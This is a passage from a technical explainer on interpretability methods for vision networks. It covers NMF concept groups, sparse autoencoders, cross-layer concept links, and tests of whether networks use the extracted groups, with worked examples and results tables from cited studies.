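| Grass behind the dog | Yes | Yes, grass | Perhaps, but it may not affect the dog's logit |

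Two networks could have the same activations in this layer but use the ears and snout differently. In one, the Labrador logit rises by 1 for each unit of ear activation and doesn't depend on the snout. In the other, it rises by 2 for each unit of snout activation and doesn't depend on the ears. As long as the ear channel is twice as active as the snout channel, both networks give the same logit. NMF finds the same group in both, and one unit of group a has an attribution of 2 in both (2×1 in the first network and 1×2 in the second), so a reader who sees only the groups can't tell the networks apart. The attributions of the individual channels would show the difference, as would a photograph of a dog with its ears out of view.

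The shared channel could be GoogLeNet's channel 55, which responds to both cats and cars. Suppose the cat group consists of channel 55 and a whisker channel, the car group consists of channel 55 and a wheel channel, and all the weights are 1. If the "tiger cat" logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of channel 55, a car also raises it through that channel. But if the logit falls by 0.5 for each unit of the wheel channel, the car group's attribution is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The later layers then cancel the car's misleading effect through channel 55, and the car group describes their behaviour better than channel 55 alone.

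If the wheel channel has no effect on the "tiger cat" logit, the car group's attribution to that logit is +0.5. Both NMF and a person looking at the two groups still separate cats from cars, but the network partly treats a car as evidence for a cat.

Sharing a channel also matters less if the two groups are rarely active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure this by multiplying three numbers: the cosine similarity of two directions, how often both are active, and the average product of their strengths when they are. The cat and car groups have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Suppose both directions are scaled to length 1 and the groups are active together at 1% of positions, each with a strength of 2. The result is then 0.5 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02. If they are never active together, it is 0. The measure describes how groups combine in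 the reconstruction, so it can't show whether later layers confuse them.

A background group such as grass can be easy to recognize and still have an attribution near zero for the Labrador logit. But some groups that look like background may affect classification. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, reports that classification relies on "Elsewhere" detectors, which implement a form of learned negation. The heat map of such a detector may highlight an object's surroundings, so a reader could easily mistake the detector for a background group.

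### One photograph or many

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that each photograph needs its own groups. One could in principle keep the channel factors from one photograph and find only their strengths in another, but those factors reflect combinations of channels that occurred in the first photograph.

For example, we can keep groups a = (2, 1, 0, 1) and b = (0, 0, 2, 1) and apply them to a photograph of a dog with its ears out of view. At one position the activations are (0, 1, 0, 1). The best non-negative strengths are 0.31 for a and 0.14 for b, which give a reconstruction of (0.62, 0.31, 0.28, 0.45). This reconstruction includes ears and whiskers that are not in the photograph, and less than a third of the snout activation. A reader would see a faint "dog's head" and a trace of "cat's whiskers". If the photograph showed a bird instead, the activation of a feather channel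 would go entirely into the residual, because neither group contains that channel.

Stacking several photographs and factorizing them together, as Collins and colleagues did with the gymnast, reduces this problem. In mixed4d, 100 photographs would give a matrix of 19,600 rows. Channels that fire together by coincidence in one photograph are less likely to do so in all of them. If the stack includes a dog without visible ears, NMF can fit the data better by separating ears from snouts, if k is large enough. But a detail that appears in only one photograph may no longer get a group.

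ICE, Zhang and colleagues' method, takes channel factors from a class's training images and keeps them fixed, computing only their strengths for new images. This is more reasonable than reusing the groups from a single photograph, because the training images cover more of the class's variation.

With a shared set of groups, researchers can also check the heat maps against human labels. Collins and colleagues marked the body parts pixel by pixel in the photographs of the gymnast, where the groups divided the body into smaller parts as k rose. They then computed each group's intersection over union, which is the area the group shares with its labelled parts divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 100%.

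| k | Groups and their overlap with the labelled parts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whole body 43% |
| 2 | Torso and waist 35%; arms, legs and head 20% |
| 3 | Torso and waist 38%; arms and head 22%; legs 33% |
| 4 | Torso and waist 40%; torso, arms and head 33%; legs 37%; background 14% |

The background group at k = 4 is presumably the one that covers the balance beam. The overlaps look low partly because the test turns each heat map into a mask by keeping roughly the strongest quarter of its values across all the photographs. A part that fills 5% of the pixels can therefore score at most 5/25, or 20%, even if the mask covers it completely. Sharpening the edges of the heat maps raised the score for the whole body from 43% to 52%, still far below the 94% of a method designed to outline objects.

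The labels can also be too coarse. For photographs of motorbikes, two of three groups got the label "wheel", though one's heat map covered the top of the wheel and the other's the bottom. The average overlap was highest for k between 3 and 5, but Collins and colleagues note that this depends partly on how finely people divided the objects when labelling them.

They also found groups for pyramids and for the parts of the Taj Mahal, although VGG-19 was trained on ImageNet, which has no class for either. A group can therefore match something people recognize even when the network has no output for it.

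### Do people see the same thing?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could recognize a group from its examples, which can't be determined from the group's overlap with labelled parts. They recruited 157 participants online. In each photograph, one group's region was highlighted, and participants chose which of five sets of example images matched it. Each set illustrated a different group from the same class, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants saw five practice photographs, then 15 test photographs.

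The groups came from NMF, clustering with k-means, or PCA. The experiment covered two networks trained on ImageNet and one adapted to a collection of bird photographs:

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA | p-value, NMF vs clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 |

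The p-value indicates how easily chance alone could produce such a difference, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but it beat clustering significantly only on Inception-V3. Each participant saw one method on one network, so each combination had only about 17 participants. The study may well have been too small to detect a modest advantage over clustering. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that NMF is at least as interpretable as clustering.

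Participants' confidence about what a group showed was a poor guide to their accuracy. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, people who saw PCA groups were right only half as often as those who saw NMF groups, yet their average confidence was about the same (78.3% against 77.7%). On Inception-V3, the PCA participants were more confident than the NMF participants (76.0% against 69.3%), though the difference wasn't significant.

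Participants also described each group in one or two words, and Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the descriptions were in meaning. The methods differed significantly only for the birds, where NMF and clustering both scored 0.70 and PCA scored 0.59. On the ImageNet networks, NMF was clearly better than PCA in matching but not significantly better in naming.

The task was also easier than interpreting an arbitrary group in an arbitrary photograph. The researchers chose test photographs from the 10% that activated each group most, and used only the five highest-weighted of the ten groups. They left out participants who scored below 20%, which probably raised the averages of the harder methods most. The test measured what people recognized, so even a perfect score would not show that the network treats a group as one thing.

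### Networks whose groups are hard to read

Sometimes the network is the problem. The CoinRun team trained new agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each size. They found eight groups in each agent by the same method, and two researchers independently judged how many were interpretable. The table gives averages over both agents and, for the groups, both researchers:

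| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Groups judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The team suspects that an agent trained on few levels can memorize them. With 100 levels, the estimated value rose smoothly during play, as if it were based on the number of steps left, and the groups responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. With many levels, memorizing no longer works, and the agent has to recognize coins and enemies wherever they appear. The team therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction.

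They call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and the results mainly illustrative. The judgements were subjective, and the two researchers sometimes disagreed widely. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the groups interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers weren't told how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could partly guess from the smoothness of the value curve. They also stopped once the trend seemed clear, which can exaggerate it.

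A group scored well for interpretability if it focused consistently on the same objects and its attribution made sense. The team assumed that background objects shouldn't matter, but an agent that has memorized its levels may use the background to tell how far it has come. A group that correctly showed this would have counted against interpretability. The low scores at 100 levels may therefore partly reflect groups that accurately showed an agent playing in an unexpected way.

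### Dictionaries with thousands of directions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite each activation vector with a few directions from a long list, take the idea of shared groups much further. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls the list an overcomplete dictionary, meaning that it holds more directions than the layer has channels. If x is the row of activations at one position, an SAE computes

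z = σ(xW + b) and x ≈ zD

Here z corresponds to a row of spatial weights in NMF, and each row of D corresponds to a channel factor. W and b are learned, and σ sets most entries of z to zero. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the K largest entries.

NMF has to search for the strengths on every new image, while a trained SAE computes them in one step. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) attributes the recent interest in SAEs to this ability to handle unseen data and to their working with standard neural-network training. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained their SAEs on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million images, usually with five times as many directions as the layer had channels, or 3,840 directions for DINOv2's 768 channels.

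A long dictionary can separate things that six groups would merge, but a different random seed can change much of it. To make the directions more stable, Fel, Lubana and colleagues developed the archetypal SAE, whose directions must be weighted averages of real activations, as in convex-NMF. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activation vectors would be impractical, so the method first reduces them to 32,000 representative points with k-means. A relaxed version allows each direction to deviate slightly from these averages. The results for DINOv2, with 2,000 directions and 90% of the weights at zero, were:

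| Method | Variation reproduced | Similarity between runs | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE thus reproduces the activations about as well as a TopK SAE and is about as stable as the factorizations. But part of this stability may come from how it is initialized. In the published pseudocode, the initial directions are some of the representative points, so runs that share these points also start from the same directions.

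Stable directions can still mix several objects, so the team tested for this separately. They made collages of four objects chosen from sets of 9 to 20, and trained each method with as many directions as there were objects. For each object, they found the direction that best predicted whether it was present. On DINOv2 activations, accuracy averaged 81% for TopK SAEs, 83% for semi-NMF and 94% for relaxed archetypal SAEs.

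Most objects are absent from any given collage, so the first two numbers are less impressive than they look. If all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would be correct 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% of the time with 20. The archetypal method's advantage is clear, but the test used images with a known number of distinct objects, which real photographs don't have.

On natural images, the relaxed archetypal SAE separated rabbits' ears, faces and paws more clearly than a TopK SAE did. It also found a direction that was active for barbers but not for their clients, and another for dogs' shadows. The barber direction would be hard to recognize from a heat map alone, since barber and client are both people in the same scene.

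A single direction may also be the wrong unit for a concept. *Into the Rabbit Hull* examined a dictionary of 32,000 directions for DINO and found patterns that didn't fit a sparse sum of nearly independent directions. It proposes that a concept may instead correspond to a region of the activation space, formed by mixing several typical examples. In that case, no single channel factor would fully describe the concept, and activations from one layer might not be enough to identify it. The paper calls its evidence for this proposal preliminary.

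### Attaching names automatically

People can inspect six groups, but not a whole SAE dictionary. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that an SAE can have more than 100,000 units, and that researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a unit and ask a language model what they have in common. This saves a lot of work, but a language model that sees only the strongest examples can make the same mistake as a person. If it saw only patches of coins, for example, it would have no reason to mention the speed square.

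Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, choose the names before the factorization instead of after it. A language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, then estimates where in the image each phrase applies. The method draws a small red circle at each position it tests and compares the marked image with the text "a photo of pointy ears".

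The method fixes the resulting similarity maps as the spatial factors and finds the non-negative channel factors that best reproduce the network's activations. For a new image, it keeps the channel factors and computes the strengths from the activations, so each group has the same name in every image. For electric guitars, the group named "maple neck" highlighted the neck each time, while the leading unnamed group from FACE highlighted different parts in different photographs.

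A consistent name can still be inaccurate. If whiskers usually appear where CLIP finds "pointy ears", the channel factor may include both. The method also can't name a concept that the language model doesn't suggest. For example, a language model is unlikely to suggest the Chinese watermark that VGG16 used to recognize cartons.

Akash and colleagues also measured how much the network's performance dropped when they removed the most important groups. Higher scores mean the groups mattered more. On 500 ImageNet classes, the named groups scored 0.902, while ordinary NMF on the same activations scored 0.507. Anchoring the groups to language changed which directions the factorization found. But FACE, whose groups have no names, scored 0.939. The score measures the effect of removing a group, so a high score doesn't show that "pointy ears" is the right name for the group.

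### Neurons that several groups share

The cat and car groups suggest that a shared channel is a source of confusion. A study of language models suggests that a network may also reuse the same part for related concepts. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2026), the final version of a 2025 preprint, applies semi-NMF to the neurons of language models. It keeps only the largest weights in each group, so that each group involves relatively few neurons.

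In GPT-2, an older language model, Shafran and colleagues found a group for each day of the week. All seven groups shared a core set of neurons, and each also had some of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the working days. When they factorized the groups themselves with smaller and smaller k, the separate days merged into broader groups such as "weekend" and "day of week".

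The researchers then tested whether these neurons had the effects their names suggest. They gave the model the prompt "I think that", amplified one set of neurons at a time, and recorded the change in the logits for the seven days. Amplifying the core neurons raised all seven logits by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered all the others, except that Thursday's neurons also raised Wednesday's logit by 0.6 and Saturday's raised Sunday's by 0.7.

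The amplification result is much better evidence than a heat map or a matching test that a set of neurons works as a unit. The core neurons belong to several groups but have a consistent meaning, roughly "day of the week". A fur channel shared by a dog group and a cat group might play a similar role in an image network, although an experiment on text can't establish that. Amplification may push activations beyond their usual range, so the result doesn't show how much these neurons contribute in ordinary sentences.

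In tests on the larger language models Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, 100 semi-NMF groups steered the generated text towards their concepts more effectively than directions from SAEs did. However, the language model that described the concepts also scored the results. The study tested fewer than 500 groups at a time and didn't compare ways of choosing the starting values, so it's unclear whether the approach would work as well with thousands of groups, or how many groups would reappear with different starting values.

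## Following groups from one layer to the next

A group for a dog's head in mixed4d draws on features that earlier layers detected, such as fur, eyes and a snout. A reader may want to see which earlier groups contributed to it. But if NMF factorizes each layer separately, one layer's groups may not fit the next layer's, because each factorization minimizes only its own layer's squared error.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and an earlier layer has a fur channel with an activation of 4 over each animal. The later layer has one group for the dog and one for the cat. In the earlier layer, a single group covering both animals reproduces the fur channel exactly, so splitting it in two would not lower NMF's reconstruction error. That group contributes to both later groups, and a reader can't see that the dog's fur contributes to one and the cat's fur to the other.

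### Making the groups compatible

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes starting with N groups already found in a later layer, then choosing an earlier layer's groups so that they combine naturally into those N groups. It calls such factorizations "compatible".

Each of these groups needs a score that the earlier units can affect. The article doesn't define one, but a reasonable choice is to hold the group's share fixed, multiply it entry by entry with the later layer's activations, and add up the products. An earlier unit's attribution to the group is then its activation times the gradient of this score, just as for a logit.

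Next, the procedure splits every activation in the earlier layer into N entries, in proportion to the absolute values of the unit's attributions. If Rₙ(p, c) is the attribution of channel c at position p to later group n, the entry for that group is

A(p, c) × |Rₙ(p, c)| ÷ (|R₁(p, c)| + … + |R_N(p, c)|)

For example, a unit with an activation of 4 and attributions of 3 and −1 to two later groups gets the entries 4 × 3/4 = 3 and 4 × 1/4 = 1. Taking absolute values keeps the matrix non-negative, as NMF requires, but discards the sign of each attribution. The unit had a negative effect on the second group, yet its entries would be the same if that attribution were +1.

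The split matrix has N columns for every channel. With six groups in mixed4d, the 512 channels of mixed4c become 3,072 columns. NMF factorizes this matrix, and the procedure then merges the duplicates by adding the N weights that each group has for the same channel. Since the N entries add up to the original activation, the merged groups approximate the original matrix.

In the fur example, suppose the fur over each animal affects only that animal's group. The split gives:

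| | Fur, dog group's column | Fur, cat group's column |
|---|---|---|
| Position over the dog | 4 | 0 |
| Position over the cat | 0 | 4 |

Reproducing this table requires two groups. After merging, one covers the dog's fur and the other covers the cat's. Their channel factors are identical, so their feature visualizations would look alike. The groups differ only in their heat maps and their links to the later layer.

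This separation may make the groups reproduce the layer less well than ordinary NMF would, because with a fixed number of groups, using two for fur leaves fewer for everything else. Also, because the signs are lost, a channel that raises a later group at one position and lowers it by the same amount at another can have identical entries at the two positions. NMF may then put both positions in one group, where their contributions cancel.

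Repeating the procedure at each layer produces groups that can be drawn as a Sankey diagram, a chart in which the width of each band shows how much flows from one item to another. Each column holds one layer's groups, and a band between two groups shows the earlier group's effect on the later one, as measured by attribution. For example, a reader could trace a class score back to a group for a dog's head, and from there to groups for fur and a snout.

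The article presents no test of these groups, and it says it "won't be surprised" if its definition of compatibility "is superseded". Working backwards also has a weakness, because NMF can have many equally good solutions. If the later layer happens to get two mixed groups that both mean "furry face", the procedure will shape the earlier groups to match them, and the bands will look just as orderly as they would if the groups weren't mixed.

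### Reading the weights

The network's weights also connect the layers, and they are the same for every photograph. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues use them to explain the car detector in mixed4c, which combines detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels from the previous layer.

Each pair of channels has a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity in the earlier channel excites the later one where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative. Since the car detector's weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, a reader can predict that an upside-down car should activate it less.

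Joint firing, weights and attribution can all give different answers about the same detector. Suppose the photograph shows a convertible with its roof down, and ignore the differences between positions. The numbers are invented:

| Earlier detector | Activation | Weight to the car detector | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Car body | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Wheel | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
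| Road | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog's snout | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

The car detector's activation is 1.2 + 3.0 = 4.2. NMF uses only the activations, so it might well group the road with the wheels and the car body. The weights show that the road has no direct effect on the car detector. They also show that a window would have raised the detector's activation and a snout would have lowered it. Attribution doesn't show these effects because both are inactive here. But the weights alone can't show that the wheels contributed most on this photograph, since that also depends on the activations.

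Weights can also link groups. *Zoom In* defines the connection between two combinations of channels as n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where n₁ and n₂ list each combination's weights on its channels and W contains the network's weights between the layers. If an earlier group has a weight of 1 on both the wheel and road channels, its connection to the car detector is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.5. All of it comes from the wheel channel, so a link between groups can still fail to show which channel is responsible.

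A diagram for a single photograph might leave out part of a circuit. For example, GoogLeNet has separate detectors for dogs' heads facing left and right over several layers, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later detectors respond to heads facing either way. If a photograph contains only a left-facing dog, the right-facing detectors may not activate. They would then appear in no group and have no attribution, although the weights clearly show the inhibition.

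Weights are harder to interpret when channels have several meanings. If two connected channels have five meanings each, their single connection stands for 25 possible relationships. The slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) therefore put understanding the neurons before understanding the weights between them. Many of GoogLeNet's connections also pass through an intermediate step with fewer channels. *Zoom In* approximates these connections by multiplying the weights on either side of that step, which ignores a ReLU.

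The best evidence that a detector's weights can show how it works comes from features much simpler than cars. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used GoogLeNet's weights to work out how it detects curves, then used the main ideas to build an artificial network by hand. The hand-built curve detectors responded to synthetic curves approximately as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations. This similarity would be hard to explain if the interpretation were badly wrong. *Zoom In* reports no such reconstruction for the car detector.

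### Tracing one channel on one image

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, adapt LRP to find what contributed to a chosen channel on a particular image. They propagate relevance back from a class score, block it at every other channel in the chosen channel's layer, and pass the rest back to earlier layers.

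They use the example of a VGG-16 channel they call "animal on branch" and a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. The channel's relevance came largely from earlier channels for horizontal wood, brown knobby textures and colourful feathers or threads. This result depends on the photograph and the class, so for another animal on a branch, the same channel's relevance might come from different earlier channels. The method also treats each channel as one concept. A polysemantic channel would be a poor starting point, because its name may not fit what it detected in the image.

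### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Fel and colleagues take a simpler approach in *CRAFT*. They look for a group's parts in an earlier layer when a person can't make sense of the group, and they don't attribute one layer to another.

The method collects images that the network assigns to one class and cuts them into crops. It averages each crop's activations over all positions, so each row of the activation matrix represents a crop instead of a position. NMF then gives each group a strength in every crop. To split a group, the method selects the 10% of crops where that group is strongest, computes their activations in an earlier layer and factorizes those activations. The resulting groups are sub-concepts of the original group, and the same step can split them again.

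An earlier layer may separate concepts that blend together near the output. But the sub-concepts it finds may not have produced the original group. If the selected crops all show parachutes, some against blue sky and some against cloud, the earlier layer may separate them by sky even if the later group ignores the sky. Each selection also shrinks the data, so 3,000 crops become 300 for the second factorization and only 30 for a third, barely more than the 25 groups used in the paper's experiments.

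Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 lay people. In the first test, participants saw five crops from one class, four of which belonged to the same concept, and had to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. In the second test, they saw one crop and decided whether it fitted better with the original concept's crops or with those of a sub-concept.

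| | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Found the odd crop, original concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the odd crop, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| p-value of the improvement | 0.18 | 0.043 |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The improvement in the first test was significant only for lay people, but the two gains were similar, at 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points. They suggest that sub-concepts are somewhat more coherent, although the original concepts were already fairly easy to recognize.

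The preference for sub-concepts was much clearer (p < 0.001 in both groups) but less surprising. A sub-concept is a smaller set of crops chosen for their similarity, so a crop will usually resemble the others in its sub-concept more than it resembles the full set. Splitting the same crops again at the same layer might have produced a similar preference, but the study didn't include that comparison. Neither test measured whether the network builds the original concept from the sub-concepts.

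### Graphs of concepts

In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) return to the idea of the 2018 diagram, but with concepts that many images share. They build an interlayer concept graph. Its nodes are directions in the activations of each layer, and its links estimate how much a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one. Each node comes with example images and maps of the pixels that produced the activations there, which they call instance-specific effective receptive fields (iERFs).

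To find the concepts, the method takes one position from each of 50,000 images, favouring positions that contribute more to the class scores. It then clusters the activation vectors in each layer with a form of k-means and uses the cluster averages as concepts. Unlike ordinary k-means, it can describe a position as a combination of several concepts.

They chose clustering because it reproduced the activations best in most of the layers they compared. But the sparse autoencoders in this comparison were weak baselines. In six of eight layers, their relative error was above 1, which is worse than replacing every activation with zero. The graph also has eight times as many concepts as channels. In a ResNet50 layer with 2,048 channels, this gives 16,384 concepts from 50,000 vectors, about three vectors per concept. Some of these concepts may describe little more than a few individual images.

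To compute a link, the method rebuilds the earlier layer's activations from its concepts and runs the layers in between. It then measures how well the result lines up with the later concept's direction v:

alignment = Σ u(p) × cos(x(p), v), summed over all positions p of the later layer

Here x(p) is the resulting activation vector and u(p) is the strength of the later concept at that position. Integrated gradients divide this alignment among the earlier concepts. The strength of the link is the sum of an earlier concept's contributions over all its positions.

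Because the links use the cosine, they depend only on direction. Suppose two earlier concepts each add 1 to the same later channel and affect nothing else, and the later concept consists of that channel. The activation is 2 with both concepts and 1 with either alone, but the cosine is 1 in every case, so both links are zero even though each concept supplied half of the activation. Kim and colleagues chose the cosine so that differences in activation scale wouldn't distort the links, but a weak link doesn't prove that a concept contributed little.

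They tested the links on 100 ImageNet images and several pairs of layers in ResNet50. They removed the earlier concepts one at a time, from the strongest link to the weakest, and recorded the highest cosine similarity between the later concept and any position. They also started with an empty layer and added concepts. Of the attribution methods they compared, integrated gradients gave the steepest fall in similarity when concepts were removed and the steepest rise when they were added. Adding only some of the concepts sometimes aligned the layer with the later concept better than adding all of them, because the remaining ones were inhibitory.

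This is good evidence that integrated gradients rank the earlier concepts better than the alternatives. But the test, like the links, measures cosine similarity, so neither accounts for the size of an activation. The test also uses the rebuilt activations, and in several layers their relative error was above 0.6, so the concepts left out more than a third of the sum of squared activations.

In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tiger cat as a boxer dog. The graph showed one route from the lower half of the image through striped legs and faces to "tiger cat", and another from the upper half to "boxer". In a second example, an attacker had altered a photograph of a border collie so that the network classified it as a sea slug. The graph linked the sea slug to earlier concepts for wrinkles, white fur and a rounded black-and-white ear. Kim and colleagues don't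 claim to have identified causes, but such routes suggest what to test next, for example by removing one of these concepts.

### Building a network whose links add up

Another option is to change the network so that the links need no approximation. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, combine two components. The first is a type of layer called B-cos, which has no added constants. Its output for an input x and a weight vector w of length 1 is

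(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

The second factor reduces the output when the input doesn't point in the same direction as the weights. If B = 2, w = (0.8, 0.6) and x = (3, 4), then w · x = 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.608. For this input, the layer acts like a linear layer with weights of 0.96 × w. The two inputs contribute 2.304 each, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. A stack of such layers has the same property.

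The second component is a sparse autoencoder inside the network. The later layers receive only its reconstruction, so no residual bypasses the concepts. Every logit is then the exact sum of the concepts' contributions. A later concept's activation can be decomposed in the same way, provided that both layers have an autoencoder. In one example, an early concept for curves contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later concept for wheels.

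Adding autoencoders to the B-cos networks lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% across the networks and layers tested.

Even when the contributions add up exactly to the output, we can't read from them how much the output would change if one input were removed. If the first input in the example drops from 3 to 0, w · x becomes 2.4 and the cosine falls to 0.6, so the output is 1.44. That is a drop of 3.17, not the 2.30 that the first input contributed, because the weights depend on the input.

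Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also removed concepts in order of importance and measured the effect, using eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. Both the top logit and the accuracy fell faster when they ranked concepts by FaCT's contributions than by gradients or Sobol indices. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because, with thousands of concepts, even more than 32,000 runs per image gave only a coarse estimate. The test measured effects on the classification, so it supports the cross-layer links only indirectly, in that they are derived in the same way as the contributions it tested.

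In early layers, much of the drop came from a few concepts active on every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect these represent the average activation. FaCT's ranking was still the best when they left those concepts in place. In a graph, though, such concepts could link strongly to almost everything while explaining little about a particular photograph.

In the FaCT study, 38 volunteers also rated concepts for interpretability on a scale of 1 to 5. FaCT's concepts scored well above individual B-cos channels. Maps of the pixels behind each concept raised the ratings further, by about half a point in early layers. The paper plots this effect for concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without the maps. Concepts picked for low ratings tend to score higher the next time, so part of the rise may be due to chance.

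The links also depend on which concepts the autoencoder finds. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained autoencoders with different levels of sparsity on the same layer, the similarity between the autoencoders' concepts was 0.76 for an early layer and 0.70 for a late one. Each autoencoder's contributions add up exactly, but another autoencoder may divide the same wheel among different early concepts. And because FaCT requires B-cos layers and inserts an autoencoder, its links describe the modified network and can't show how the original GoogLeNet assembled its car detector.

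## Testing whether the network uses the groups

NMF factorizes only one layer's activations, so researchers have to intervene to find out whether later layers use the groups. They replace the activations with a reconstruction built from the groups, remove a group, or edit the weights that connect it to the next layer, and then measure the effect. They also test whether people who have seen the groups can predict the network's answers.

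### Replacing the activations with the reconstruction

The simplest test is to run the later layers on SC instead of A. If the output stays the same, the groups contain the information the network needed to produce it.

Zhang and colleagues measured this in two ways. They calculated the share of images for which the network predicts the same class from the reconstruction as from the original activations, and the relative error of the logit for the correct class. If two photographs have logits of 10 and 8 and the reconstructions give 9 and 8.5, the errors add up to 1.5 and the logits to 18, so the relative error is 8.3%.

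The experiments factorized the last convolutional layer of two ResNet50 networks, one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and one for 200 kinds of birds. Each class had its own set of groups, ranging from 5 to 50 in steps of five. PCA preserved the predictions best on both measures. NMF was close behind, though the gap grew with the number of groups, and clustering did worst. With 30 or more groups, classifying images from the PCA or NMF reconstructions reduced accuracy by 2–5%. The classification test was fairly lenient because it considered only the top five classes.

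Zhang and colleagues suggest that a user could discard the original final layers and classify images from the reconstruction instead when a wrong explanation would be harmful. The explanation would then describe the new classifier exactly, but the user would have to accept the 2–5% drop.

PCA ranked first on this test even though people recognized its groups far less often than NMF's, so the test is a poor measure of whether groups are meaningful. The result of a replacement depends only on the product SC, so the test can't distinguish between two ways of factoring the same product into S and C. In the matrix with three positions, groups a and b and the two mixed groups all pass perfectly, although the two pairs have different attributions.

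A reconstruction that changes the prediction is more informative than one that preserves it, because it shows that the residual contained something the network needed. Attributions computed from that reconstruction explain the changed prediction instead of the original one.

### Adding the prediction to the objective

A reconstruction can fail this test even when its squared error is small. Suppose there are only two classes, and the final layer gives "Labrador retriever" a logit of 5 and "tiger cat" a logit of 4. The Labrador's probability is then 73%. Now suppose the reconstruction omits an activation of 0.2 in a channel whose weight is 10 for the Labrador and 0 for the cat. This adds 0.04 to the squared error, but it lowers the Labrador's logit to 3 and its probability to 27%.

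*FACE* therefore minimizes a sum of two terms:

½‖A − SC‖² + λ × KL(p ‖ q)

Here p contains the class probabilities that the network computes from the real activations, and q contains those it computes from the reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ) over all classes. It is zero when p and q are equal. In the example it is 0.73 × ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) + 0.27 × ln(0.27 ÷ 0.73), or about 0.46. The user chooses λ, the weight of the second term. Because this term depends on the classifier, the multiplicative rule for NMF no longer works. The method instead takes small gradient steps and sets any negative entry of S or C to zero after each step.

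Pinsker's inequality limits the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities in p and q to √(2 × KL). In the example, the sum is 0.92 and the limit is 0.96. The limit is small only if the search reaches a small divergence.

The experiments used 25 groups per class and compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT, which both use NMF without the second term. The images came from ImageNet, from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and from CelebA, a collection of faces. One test used only images that the network had classified correctly. For the COCO class "train", ResNet-34 gave the right answer for only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions of these images. It gave the right answer for all of FACE's reconstructions, in this class and in all the others. For "English springer", all three methods preserved the top answer, but ICE and CRAFT changed the probabilities a lot, which a count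 of correct answers would not show.

The next table gives the average KL divergence, with the squared error per activation in brackets. Lower is better for both.

| Images and network | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.359 (0.296) | 0.240 (0.451) | 0.220 (0.497) |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.469 (0.117) | 0.400 (0.191) | 0.221 (0.180) |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.596 (0.308) | 0.600 (0.457) | 0.458 (0.462) |
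| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.212 (0.148) | 0.110 (0.498) | 0.021 (0.375) |

In every row, ICE has the smallest squared error but FACE has the smallest divergence, so accurate activations don't guarantee accurate predictions. FACE's divergence is only slightly smaller than CRAFT's in the first row.

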